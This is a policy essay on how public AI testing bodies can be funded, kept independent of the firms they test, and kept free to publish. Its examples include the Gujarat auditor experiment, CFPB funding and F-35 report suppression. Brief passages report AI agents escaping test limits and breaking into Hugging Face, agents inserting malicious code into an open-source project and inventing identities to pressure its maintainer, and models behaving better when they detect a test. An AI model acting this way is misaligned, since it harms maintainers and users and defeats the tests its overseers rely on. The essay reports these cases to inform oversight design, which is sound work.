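Critics worry that a body will go easy on the firms that pay for it, and the record of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised American savings banks, gives that worry some support. Fees from the banks funded the office. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that the largest of them, Washington Mutual, had supplied between 12% and 15% of the office's income. It also found that the office had seen serious problems in the bank's lending for years and had done little about them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008,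 and Congress later abolished the office.

The fees were only part of the problem, because lenders could also choose their supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the country, moved from another regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision. A supervisor that loses income when a bank leaves has a strong reason to be lenient, as do auditors when companies choose and pay them. A compulsory levy gives a firm much less influence if the firm cannot choose who tests it and owes the same amount whatever the tests find.

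Payers can also gain influence by negotiating the terms of funding. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and the fees now cover around two thirds of the cost of its work on medicines. Every five years the agency negotiates with the industry before Congress renews the fees, and the agreements include deadlines for reviewing new drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis was right, the deadlines caused the harm, and a testing body could avoid it if the legislature set the terms without a negotiation.

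A further difficulty with AI is that very few firms would pay. Washington Mutual supplied about an eighth of its supervisor's income, whereas in the example above one of two companies might supply half. A levy that rises with revenue would also give the body's managers a mild interest in the industry's growth, though ministers who fund testing from taxes already have that interest. Charging more companies, including the cloud providers that sell access to models, would help. If the treasury collected the money and the body kept a year's costs in reserve, no single company's refusal to pay would stop the tests.

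A levy suits a body with a legal right to test models but is riskier for one that depends on voluntary access, as AISI and the US centre do. A company that resents the bill can withhold its next model. If the government charged only companies that take part, the levy would penalise cooperation. Legislators should therefore establish the right of access before the levy or in the same act.

### Permanent funding outside the yearly budget

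Congress tried to give the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer lending law, funding that requires neither a yearly vote nor a levy. Under the 2010 law that created the bureau, its director decides how much it needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve transfers that amount from its earnings. The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

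A trade association of payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court disagreed in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and authorises spending from it for stated purposes. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the arrangement let the bureau escape Congress's control over spending. Congress can therefore lawfully fund a testing body in this way, although the decision did not protect the money from political attack.

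In July 2025 Congress cut the cap from 12% to 6.5%, which reduced the maximum for that year from about $823 million to about $446 million. It used a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while yearly spending bills normally need 60 of the 100 votes. Reconciliation can change permanent funding but not yearly appropriations, so a body with permanent funding avoids the annual vote but is easier to cut in a year when one party controls Congress and the presidency.

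The bureau's leadership was a more immediate danger to its funding. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting director and told the Federal Reserve that he would request nothing for the next quarter, because the bureau already held about $712 million. The law lets the director judge what the bureau needs, so this was not obviously an abuse, but Vought also tried to dismiss most of the staff. In November 2025 the Justice Department went further, advising that the Federal Reserve had no "combined earnings" to transfer because the Federal Reserve had been making losses. A federal judge rejected that reading in December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

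The 2010 law protected the bureau against a hostile Congress but relied on a friendly director, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2020 the President has been able to dismiss the director at will. A legislature that copies the arrangement should have the money transfer automatically, in a fixed amount on a fixed date, so that nobody has to request it. A director could still refuse to spend it, but a large unspent balance in the published accounts would be much easier to notice than a missing request.

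### Loans and gifts

One-off money can help a new body start quickly. In July 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The award equalled the institute's annual budget. GSA, which runs the fund, argued that one central place for testing AI would save the government billions of dollars.

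The award was partly a loan, because from February 2024 the fund required agencies to repay at least half of any new award, according to MeriTalk. The institute therefore probably had to repay at least $5 million. Repayment makes sense for an agency that replaces an old computer system and then spends less on maintenance. A testing body has no such savings, and any savings from its work go to other agencies, which do not owe the loan.

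The fund has also been an unreliable source. Congress gave it $25 million a year from 2019 to 2021, then $1 billion in a single 2021 law, and only $5 million for 2026. Its legal authority expired in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress earmarks $5M for TMF in fiscal 2026 funding bills*. FedScoop's *AI can save veterans’ time, but TMF head says reauthorization needed* (2026) reports that Jessie Posilkin, the fund's acting director, said agencies did not want long-term loans during the contraction of 2025, when they could not tell what shape they would be in a year later. A loan is therefore suitable for buying equipment or building test software once, but not for paying salaries.

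Donors may expect something in return for their gifts. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme of research grants whose backers include Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, a company whose models AISI tests. The money goes to outside researchers and not to AISI's own tests, which makes the arrangement easier to defend. AISI has also named the backers publicly.

Companies often make a less visible gift by letting testers use their models without charge. This saves public money, but any company could then reduce the number of tests by starting to charge. In the example above with 12 models and runs at $500 each, computing accounts for $36 million of a $61 million budget. If the companies waived all of those charges, they would be covering more than half the cost of testing their own products.

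## Staying independent of the companies under test

A testing body needs free computing from the companies whose models it tests. It also needs access to the models, preferably before their public release, and staff who understand how the models work, many of whom learned this by working for the companies. A company can influence a testing body through each of these needs, even if it neither funds nor manages the body.

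### Access to unreleased models

Like AISI and the US centre, private evaluators can test a new model only if the company consents, and some have published the terms they were given. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days. Testing often needs 20 business days or more under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

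Companies have ordinary reasons to keep tests short, since a delay costs sales and every outsider with access might leak something. But a tester who runs out of time may report finding no dangerous ability, and readers can easily conclude that the model has none.

Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified American testing process in June 2026, asks participating developers to make certain models available to the government for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Twenty business days take four weeks, so even the maximum leaves only about two days to spare. Developers may decline to take part, and a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warns that some will, partly because the benchmarks are classified and companies cannot see what the government is testing.

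Access just before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face supports this, because the OpenAI agents responsible had escaped the limits of a test. Some evaluators therefore want to examine models during training, which requires much more trust from the company than two weeks' access to a finished model.

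*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give assessors access through one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the next level, they see more confidential information and assess the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this.

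Deeper access includes interviews with company staff, who need to feel free to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI, whichever account of the dismissals is true.

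Government bodies probably have some bargaining power over the companies, although Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Companies want contracts and good relations with governments, and a government that feels shut out can legislate. But ministers hold this power, and a minister who hopes the company will invest in the country may prefer not to use it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* argues that the US centre's security tests may be rigorous but "are not independent of industry influence", since the centre works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. There seems to be no documented case of the centre or AISI softening a finding to keep its access, though outsiders would struggle to detect one.

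A legal right of access, which the Commons business committee wants for Britain, would remove most of this leverage. Until then, a body can write better agreements with companies. These should set a minimum number of working days for testing, counted from when the testers' access works, and let the testers choose which version they examine, including one without safeguards. They should also allow the body to announce that a company refused or cut short a test.

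### Computing and model credits

OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their models, to support Britain's £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Eastern Eye. The credits may also support related work on disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, for which the government set aside another £65 million. At its maximum, the companies' offer is larger than the two government sums combined.

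The offer is worth less than it sounds, because "up to" sets no minimum and credits can normally be spent only with the company that issued them. They also cost the company less than their list price. Still, a lab that builds its methods around two companies' models would face a large bill if the credits stopped. The lab's job includes identifying biological risks that could arise as AI becomes more powerful, and some of those risks may come from the donors' models.

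Refusing credits from the companies it tests would be a mistake if the lab needs the best models to detect biological threats, since only a few companies sell such models. The government could instead have the companies commit to a fixed amount over several years, in a contract that bars them from cancelling over the lab's findings. It could also keep enough cash in reserve to buy a year's use of the models at full price.

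Computing that a company donates for tests of its own model needs separate treatment. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Free access is no longer a favour if every company has to provide it and the testers decide how much computing they need.

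METR, a nonprofit evaluator funded by donations, uses model access and computing credits from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It takes no payment from the companies, but it disclosed in a report quoted by NPR that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A public body could reduce this incentive by accepting free computing only for tests of the supplier's own models and paying for the rest.

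Some tests also need things that the companies cannot or will not supply. One evaluator told Axios that to test responsibly whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against Russia and North Korea. An AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. A government tester might be able to get this information from its country's intelligence agencies, which a nonprofit cannot do.

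### Staff who have worked for the companies

Few people can test an advanced AI model well, and most of them have some tie to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a policy that balances "required skills and potential bias".

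A ban on hiring from industry would deprive a testing body of much more expertise than recusal, which keeps people away only from cases in which they have an interest. Suppose that half of the 36 testers in the earlier budget example came from three AI companies, six from each. If each stayed away from a former employer's models, at least 30 testers would be available for any company's model. A body that refused to hire from industry would have 18, or would have to fill the other posts with people who had never worked on such a model. A director who had left one of the companies could hand its tests to a deputy.

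American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would affect the value of shares they own, or the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. For a year after leaving an employer, they should normally stay out of cases involving it unless their agency agrees. Shares are a particular problem in AI because companies pay much of their staff's salaries in them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. A testing body should require recruits to sell their shares before they test anything that could affect the price.

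A tester's hope of a future job with a company is harder to police than a past job there, because nobody else may know about it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving from industry to audit work and for those moving the other way. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year if the company's chief executive or finance chief had worked on its audit while at the firm. An AI testing body could hardly stop testing a company because the company had hired one of its testers, so its cooling-off rule would have to apply to the tester.

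Such a rule deters recruits, especially people who plan to return to industry after two or three years. Because the industry is so small, a year's ban on joining any company whose model a tester has examined could rule out every likely employer. The body could reduce the harm by paying people while they wait. If a quarter of the 36 testers left each year and all had to wait, paying each a year's salary would cost about $1.4 million at the pay assumed earlier, or about 2% of the $60.9 million budget in the middle version of the example.

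Staff seconded from a company bring in current expertise quickly, but they usually remain its employees and expect to go back. The main American scheme for lending staff to federal agencies covers universities, nonprofits and state governments but excludes companies. Testing bodies elsewhere should probably copy that limit. A company can still send engineers to explain how a model works, as long as they do not design the tests or write up the results.

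### The chair of ARIA and Anthropic

In September 2026, a dispute arose in Britain over a conflict of interest too broad for recusal to resolve. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI, but does not test AI models. Matt Clifford, its chair since July 2022, had also advised the previous prime minister on AI and devised the government's AI action plan, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. At the start of September, Clifford accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair.

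On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic. She also asked whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal.

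Clifford resigned three days later, saying that the new job should not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that he agreed, at the Secretary of State's request, to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. On the day of the resignation, Liam Byrne, another committee chair, wrote to the business secretary asking for details of an "arrangement" that Anthropic had described to the media, under which Clifford would stay out of Anthropic-related business at ARIA. In the letter, the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology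 companies.

Recusal works when a board member has a narrow interest, because they can leave the room while colleagues discuss a single grant. But ARIA's chair helps set the direction of research that could benefit Anthropic or its rivals, and learns what other researchers are planning. The problem would be worse at an evaluation body, since a poor result for one company helps its competitors. A head or board member with a current job at an AI company would have an interest in nearly every test, whereas someone who had left the industry and sold their shares would have far less at stake. The appointment rules should make this distinction in advance. The department had apparently accepted Clifford's arrangement, and he resigned only after press coverage and a letter from a committee chair.

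### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Private auditors depend on AI companies more directly, because the companies can hire and drop them. The White House accord of September 2026 lets AI companies choose their own outside auditors. That month Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. After the Enron scandal, American law stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI evaluators.

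Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It said on its blog that the work was urgent, that no settled way to fund independent evaluation existed, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors worry whether, after an unfavourable report, "my business [is] going to dry up". METR avoids this problem by relying on donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Most evaluators could not raise that much, and METR's donors could also lose interest.

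### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their auditors, and on how to fix the resulting problems, comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports.

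Before the study, regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

The study covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of which made textiles. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each factory in the reformed system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then re-tested a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned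 about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers secretly re-tested some factories under the old system as well. Auditors there had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, but the re-tests found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

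| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee for an audit | About $480 | About $900 |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-test particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at their other factories. This suggests that the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

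About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group made the average reduction look larger, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

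The dirtiest factories did nearly all the cleaning up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Factories slightly over the limit faced a closure warning or lost their electricity in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for those at over ten times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment lasted only two years, and the re-testers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. In 2012 the regulator approved a permanent scheme with random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors, but did not introduce it until January 2015, according to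 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped to fund the study.

### How far the results apply to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that the same firms behaved differently when somebody else chose and paid them. It suggests that certifying auditors is not enough, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. This is a problem for the FRONTIER Act's plan to have AI companies hire government-licensed verifiers. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that government oversight will stop the verifiers from "rubber-stamping" what companies want. But Gujarat's regulator also oversaw the auditors, and it considered their audits so inaccurate that it barely reviewed them.

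Measurement is much harder in AI. Water samples are tested against a legal limit with a standard laboratory method, so a second team can repeat the reading. An AI model's score depends on how skilfully the testers question it and what tools they give it, so two honest testers could get quite different answers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from single models to systems of many agents, and called the situation "a mess". Re-testers would need a frozen copy of the model and the first team's exact methods. Paying auditors for accuracy could also end up rewarding them for guessing what the re-testers would find.

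OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models may also behave better when they detect a test. Gujarat's factories could similarly run their pollution controls for the day of an audit, because auditors arranged their visits in advance.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign to its factories in the first year. AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide. Many have ties to the companies, and some specialise in a single danger, so random assignment could send a biology specialist to test hacking. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, which would suit audits of AI companies.

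The fall in pollution in Gujarat depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. Neither the United States nor Britain has a regulator that can punish an AI company for a bad test result, so better reports might inform the public without changing what the companies do. Even in Gujarat, around three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, despite the risk of closure, though some may not have been eligible.

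A public testing body would be well placed to do the re-tests. If private auditors did all 36 rounds of testing in the earlier example, re-testing a random fifth would take about seven rounds, or seven person-years, which even the US centre could afford on its present budget. The auditors would not know which of their results the public body would check.

### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat system for American AI companies. Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, object that AI safety claims rest on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. That overlooks the tests by AISI and the US centre, but it describes most private auditing accurately. The memo makes four recommendations, which would work roughly in this order:

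1. The government creates a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors against minimum standards.
3. AI companies that opt in pay fees to the clearinghouse, which finances the auditors and helps new firms enter the market.
4. The clearinghouse decides which auditor examines which company, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one.

Garcia and Singh want the government to supervise private auditors, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse that would supervise the auditors would also be a federal body. If it can accredit auditors and revoke their accreditation, it probably exercises executive power, so a President could dismiss its head and influence who audits whom. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit "auditor of auditors"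 modelled on the PCAOB, whose standards the government would approve, but the PCAOB's troubles in 2025 suggest that being a nonprofit offers limited protection.

The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness. A company that dislikes its assigned auditor or the auditor's report can stop paying and leave, and so regain much of the influence that assigning auditors was meant to remove. The companies with the most to hide would also have the least reason to join, though a voluntary scheme might still attract companies if insurers or government buyers demanded its audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government contracts.

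Companies can also reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal's four recommendations do not include re-tests, without which an assigned auditor could still do careless work or accept a private payment. This is why the Gujarat researchers thought assignment, fixed pay and re-tests depended on one another.

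Some critics oppose outside evaluation altogether. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such evaluation ends up helping the companies. One commenter replied that a law is easier to pass when evaluators already exist, because legislators then only have to make evaluation compulsory. That seems right if legislators act, but until then a company can cite a favourable audit as a reason to leave things as they are.

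The federation has also published a plan that would use no industry money for classified tests. The Pentagon would assign the tests to existing government-funded research centres that may accept only limited outside work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The NSA would still decide which models the rules cover. AI companies could not reward or punish the centres financially, but they could still refuse to hand over a model, and the centres would depend on the Pentagon, which buys AI from the same companies.

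## Securing the right to publish

A body has little influence if nobody outside the government may read its findings, even if it has enough money, full access and no ties to the companies it tests. Officials can usually keep findings from the public without banning a report, by delaying its approval or classifying part of it. Sometimes the tested company's contract forbids release.

### How officials and companies stop a report

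The simplest way to stop a government body from publishing is an order, like the one that paused the US centre's public reports in June 2026. An order works when no law requires the body to publish, and it requires no written reason, but outsiders can notice when reports stop.

A government can block a report by never finishing its clearance, which is harder to notice than an outright refusal. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, must submit each report to the prime minister, who can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference. The law set no deadline, and Johnson cleared the report only after that December's general election. The committee then had no members until July 2020, when it published the report.

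Officials can also classify or otherwise restrict a report. GAO has reviewed the F-35 fighter jet, a $1.6 trillion programme, every year since Congress required it to in 2005. In June 2026 the Pentagon decided that the latest review contained "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is not secret but that officials must still protect. GAO could therefore publish only the review's title (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time*, 2026). GAO cannot overrule such a decision, because it may not release information that an executive agency has classified or controlled (Federation of American Scientists, 2015). Congress's four defence committees still received the report. Britain, which flies the F-35, had not seen it by September (Allison, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, 2026).

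The Pentagon gave no details of what needed protecting, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*. It was probably not trying to hide all the jet's faults, since earlier that month GAO had published another F-35 report, which showed that the share of time the jets could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. Officials who classify a document must mark which paragraphs are secret, but this is optional for the lesser label, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon was protecting one table or the whole text.

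Companies can use contracts to block the publication of test results. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that barred customers from publishing such tests without its permission, and other software firms copied it. An AI company that gives testers access voluntarily can ask for the same term. Some confidentiality is fair, because testers see unreleased products, and American federal employees who disclose trade secrets can go to prison. An access agreement should therefore list what is secret, such as training methods, and state that the model's name, the fact of the test and the scores are not.

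### The seven-day letter

American inspectors general can get a serious problem to Congress quickly through a procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant problems" in how the agency runs its programmes must report them to its head immediately. The head then has seven calendar days to send the report to Congress, and may add comments but not change the text. In October 2019, the Environmental Protection Agency's acting inspector general used a seven-day letter to report that the agency's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate with investigators.

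Such letters are rare. The Transportation Department's inspector general told a House committee that the office had issued none between January 2009 and August 2012, according to DOT-OIG (2012). The threat of a letter may be enough, since an agency head who would have to forward it has a reason to fix the problem first. Inspectors general may also be reluctant to send one, and the number of letters does not show which explanation is right.

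The procedure relies on the agency head to pass the letter to Congress. A similar seven-day rule for intelligence whistleblowers failed in 2019. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and gave it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. The Justice Department advised that the complaint did not meet the legal definition, and Maguire held it back. The inspector general told the congressional committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, and they received it about two weeks later. A testing body's version should let the director write to the committee directly. It would also have to cover dangers in a company's product, because the existing letter covers only problems inside the agency.

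The letter goes to Congress, not to the public. A different rule requires most inspectors general to post audits online within three days of giving the agency head the final version. The law does not explicitly require this of the inspectors general for the CIA and the wider intelligence community.

### What audit offices may publish

The international association of national audit offices declared in Mexico in 2007 that such offices should be free to decide the content and timing of their reports and to publish them. Britain's National Audit Office comes close to this. Its head may report to the House of Commons, and a department can dispute the facts in a draft but cannot veto the report. Legislators can still suppress a report, however. In 1992 the Commons Public Accounts Committee kept secret the office's report on the Al-Yamamah arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which appears to be the only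 one the office has ever withheld.

GAO's rules are a good defence against endless clearance. GAO generally gives an agency 7 to 30 days to comment on a draft. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* provision, it may allow longer only if the agency shows that it needs more time and that the extension is likely to make the report more accurate. An agency that stays silent cannot delay the report. The final version must list any significant changes GAO made because of the agency's comments and explain why it made them, which discourages officials from lobbying privately for softer wording.

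According to GAO's *The Report Process*, the office typically issues a report about 14 days after it receives agency comments. Members of Congress who requested the work can delay its release for up to 30 days, while reports required by law become public immediately. These rules did not help GAO publish the F-35 report, which was required by law, because the Pentagon's label took precedence.

GAO publishes a list, *Restricted Reports*, of the reports issued since September 2014 that it is not allowed to release, except any whose titles are classified. The titles often state the conclusion. The Pentagon restricted the text of one 2022 report, but the public could still learn its main finding from the title, "Aircraft Mission Capable Goals Were Generally Not Met". The title of the blocked F-35 report, however, describes it only as an "update".

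### The Pentagon test office's annual report

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director of the Pentagon's test office, known as DOT&E, must send the annual report to Congress by 31 January. The armed services may comment, but the director can leave out comments that arrive late. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. In 2026 the report went to Congress on 13 March, about six weeks late (DOT&E, 2026). The office had lost half its staff the previous year.

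The public has not always received the same report as Congress. In December 2021 Raymond O'Toole, the office's acting head, announced a restricted version containing details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021). The public version left out performance data on more than 20 weapons programmes, including the Ford-class aircraft carrier. The Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, then obtained and released the restricted version. Inside Defense reported that this version put the F-35 fleet's average availability at 61%, below the Pentagon's goal. Breaking Defense found little in the restricted F-35 section that would surprise people who followed the programme closely, which suggests that the office restricted more than it needed to.

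Members of Congress complained, and in January 2023 the office resumed publishing the detail. Congress had changed the law a month earlier. If the director sends Congress a classified or controlled report, the director must now also send a version that is neither. But the law sets no minimum for what that version contains, so even the thin public report of January 2022 would have complied.

The test office's public report for fiscal 2025 includes the finding that none of the F-35s delivered that year with a new set of computers, called TR-3, was capable of combat. The details needed to judge how serious this is are in a classified report, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). Even so, readers learned more about the F-35 from the public report than from GAO's review three months later. One likely reason is that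 the law requires an unrestricted version of the test office's report, while no similar rule seems to cover GAO's.

### What AISI publishes and who decides

AISI has none of these legal protections, yet it publishes more about AI models than the US centre now does. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models under colour names such as "red" and "purple", which hid the companies that made them, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). By early 2026 it had tested 22 models anonymously, all of them vulnerable to jailbreaks, and published two detailed evaluations, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results to show how fast abilities are growing. These combined results help a minister plan but are less useful to a hospital choosing between two products.

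AISI has since become more specific. Its July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, written with the US centre, named the model and gave scores. In August, AISI disclosed a testing incident about a week after it happened and named the developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. AISI also publishes research, benchmarks and testing software.

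No statute specifies who decides what AISI releases. It is part of a government department, so ministers can block a report. Early on, it said it would publish a selection of its results and leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Companies also see its findings and use them to strengthen their safeguards. Anyone can request a report under Britain's freedom of information law, but the government can refuse on grounds of national security or commercial interest. AISI's letter on AI risks became public in November at the prime minister's request.

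### The case for secrecy

Publishing some findings would help attackers. If testers publish the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards, anyone can copy it. A report on how a model helped with a biological weapon is more dangerous, because nobody can patch a pathogen or recall instructions once they are online. Test questions also need protection, since a company could train its next model on them.

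In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the methods from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials had no good way to give the full text to the scientists and health agencies who needed it. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year with their methods. Redaction is hard to defend without an agreed list of who can read the full version.

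As a compromise, security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw first and publish it after a fixed period, even if the maker has not repaired it. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The deadline matters because companies are slower to fix flaws that the public does not know about. But a fixed deadline does not suit every AI model. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot repair the copies that other people have downloaded, so the details of a jailbreak may have to stay secret permanently.

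Secrecy also harms defenders, who cannot guard against a weakness they have not heard of. The R Street Institute, a think tank, published a coalition letter arguing that the Pentagon test report is a critical tool for Congress largely because it is public. In *GAO opens up about secret reports*, the institute also accepted that GAO might reasonably withhold some reports for a time, such as a review of information security at the Library of Congress. These positions are compatible because security concerns justify delaying a report and cutting particular passages, but seldom justify hiding the scores. Attackers can learn from a bad score which model to try, but they can also try every model themselves, which most buyers cannot do.

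### A design with several versions

The legislature should require the body to publish its findings, whereas the House bill on the US centre would only allow it to. On the first day of testing, the director would register the evaluation with a legislative committee and set two release dates, one for a short verdict and one for a longer public report. If nobody objected, both would be published on those dates.

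The verdict would fit on one page and list the model and version, how much time and access the testers had, and, for each danger, whether the model crossed a threshold set before testing. American regulators similarly turn car crash tests into star ratings.

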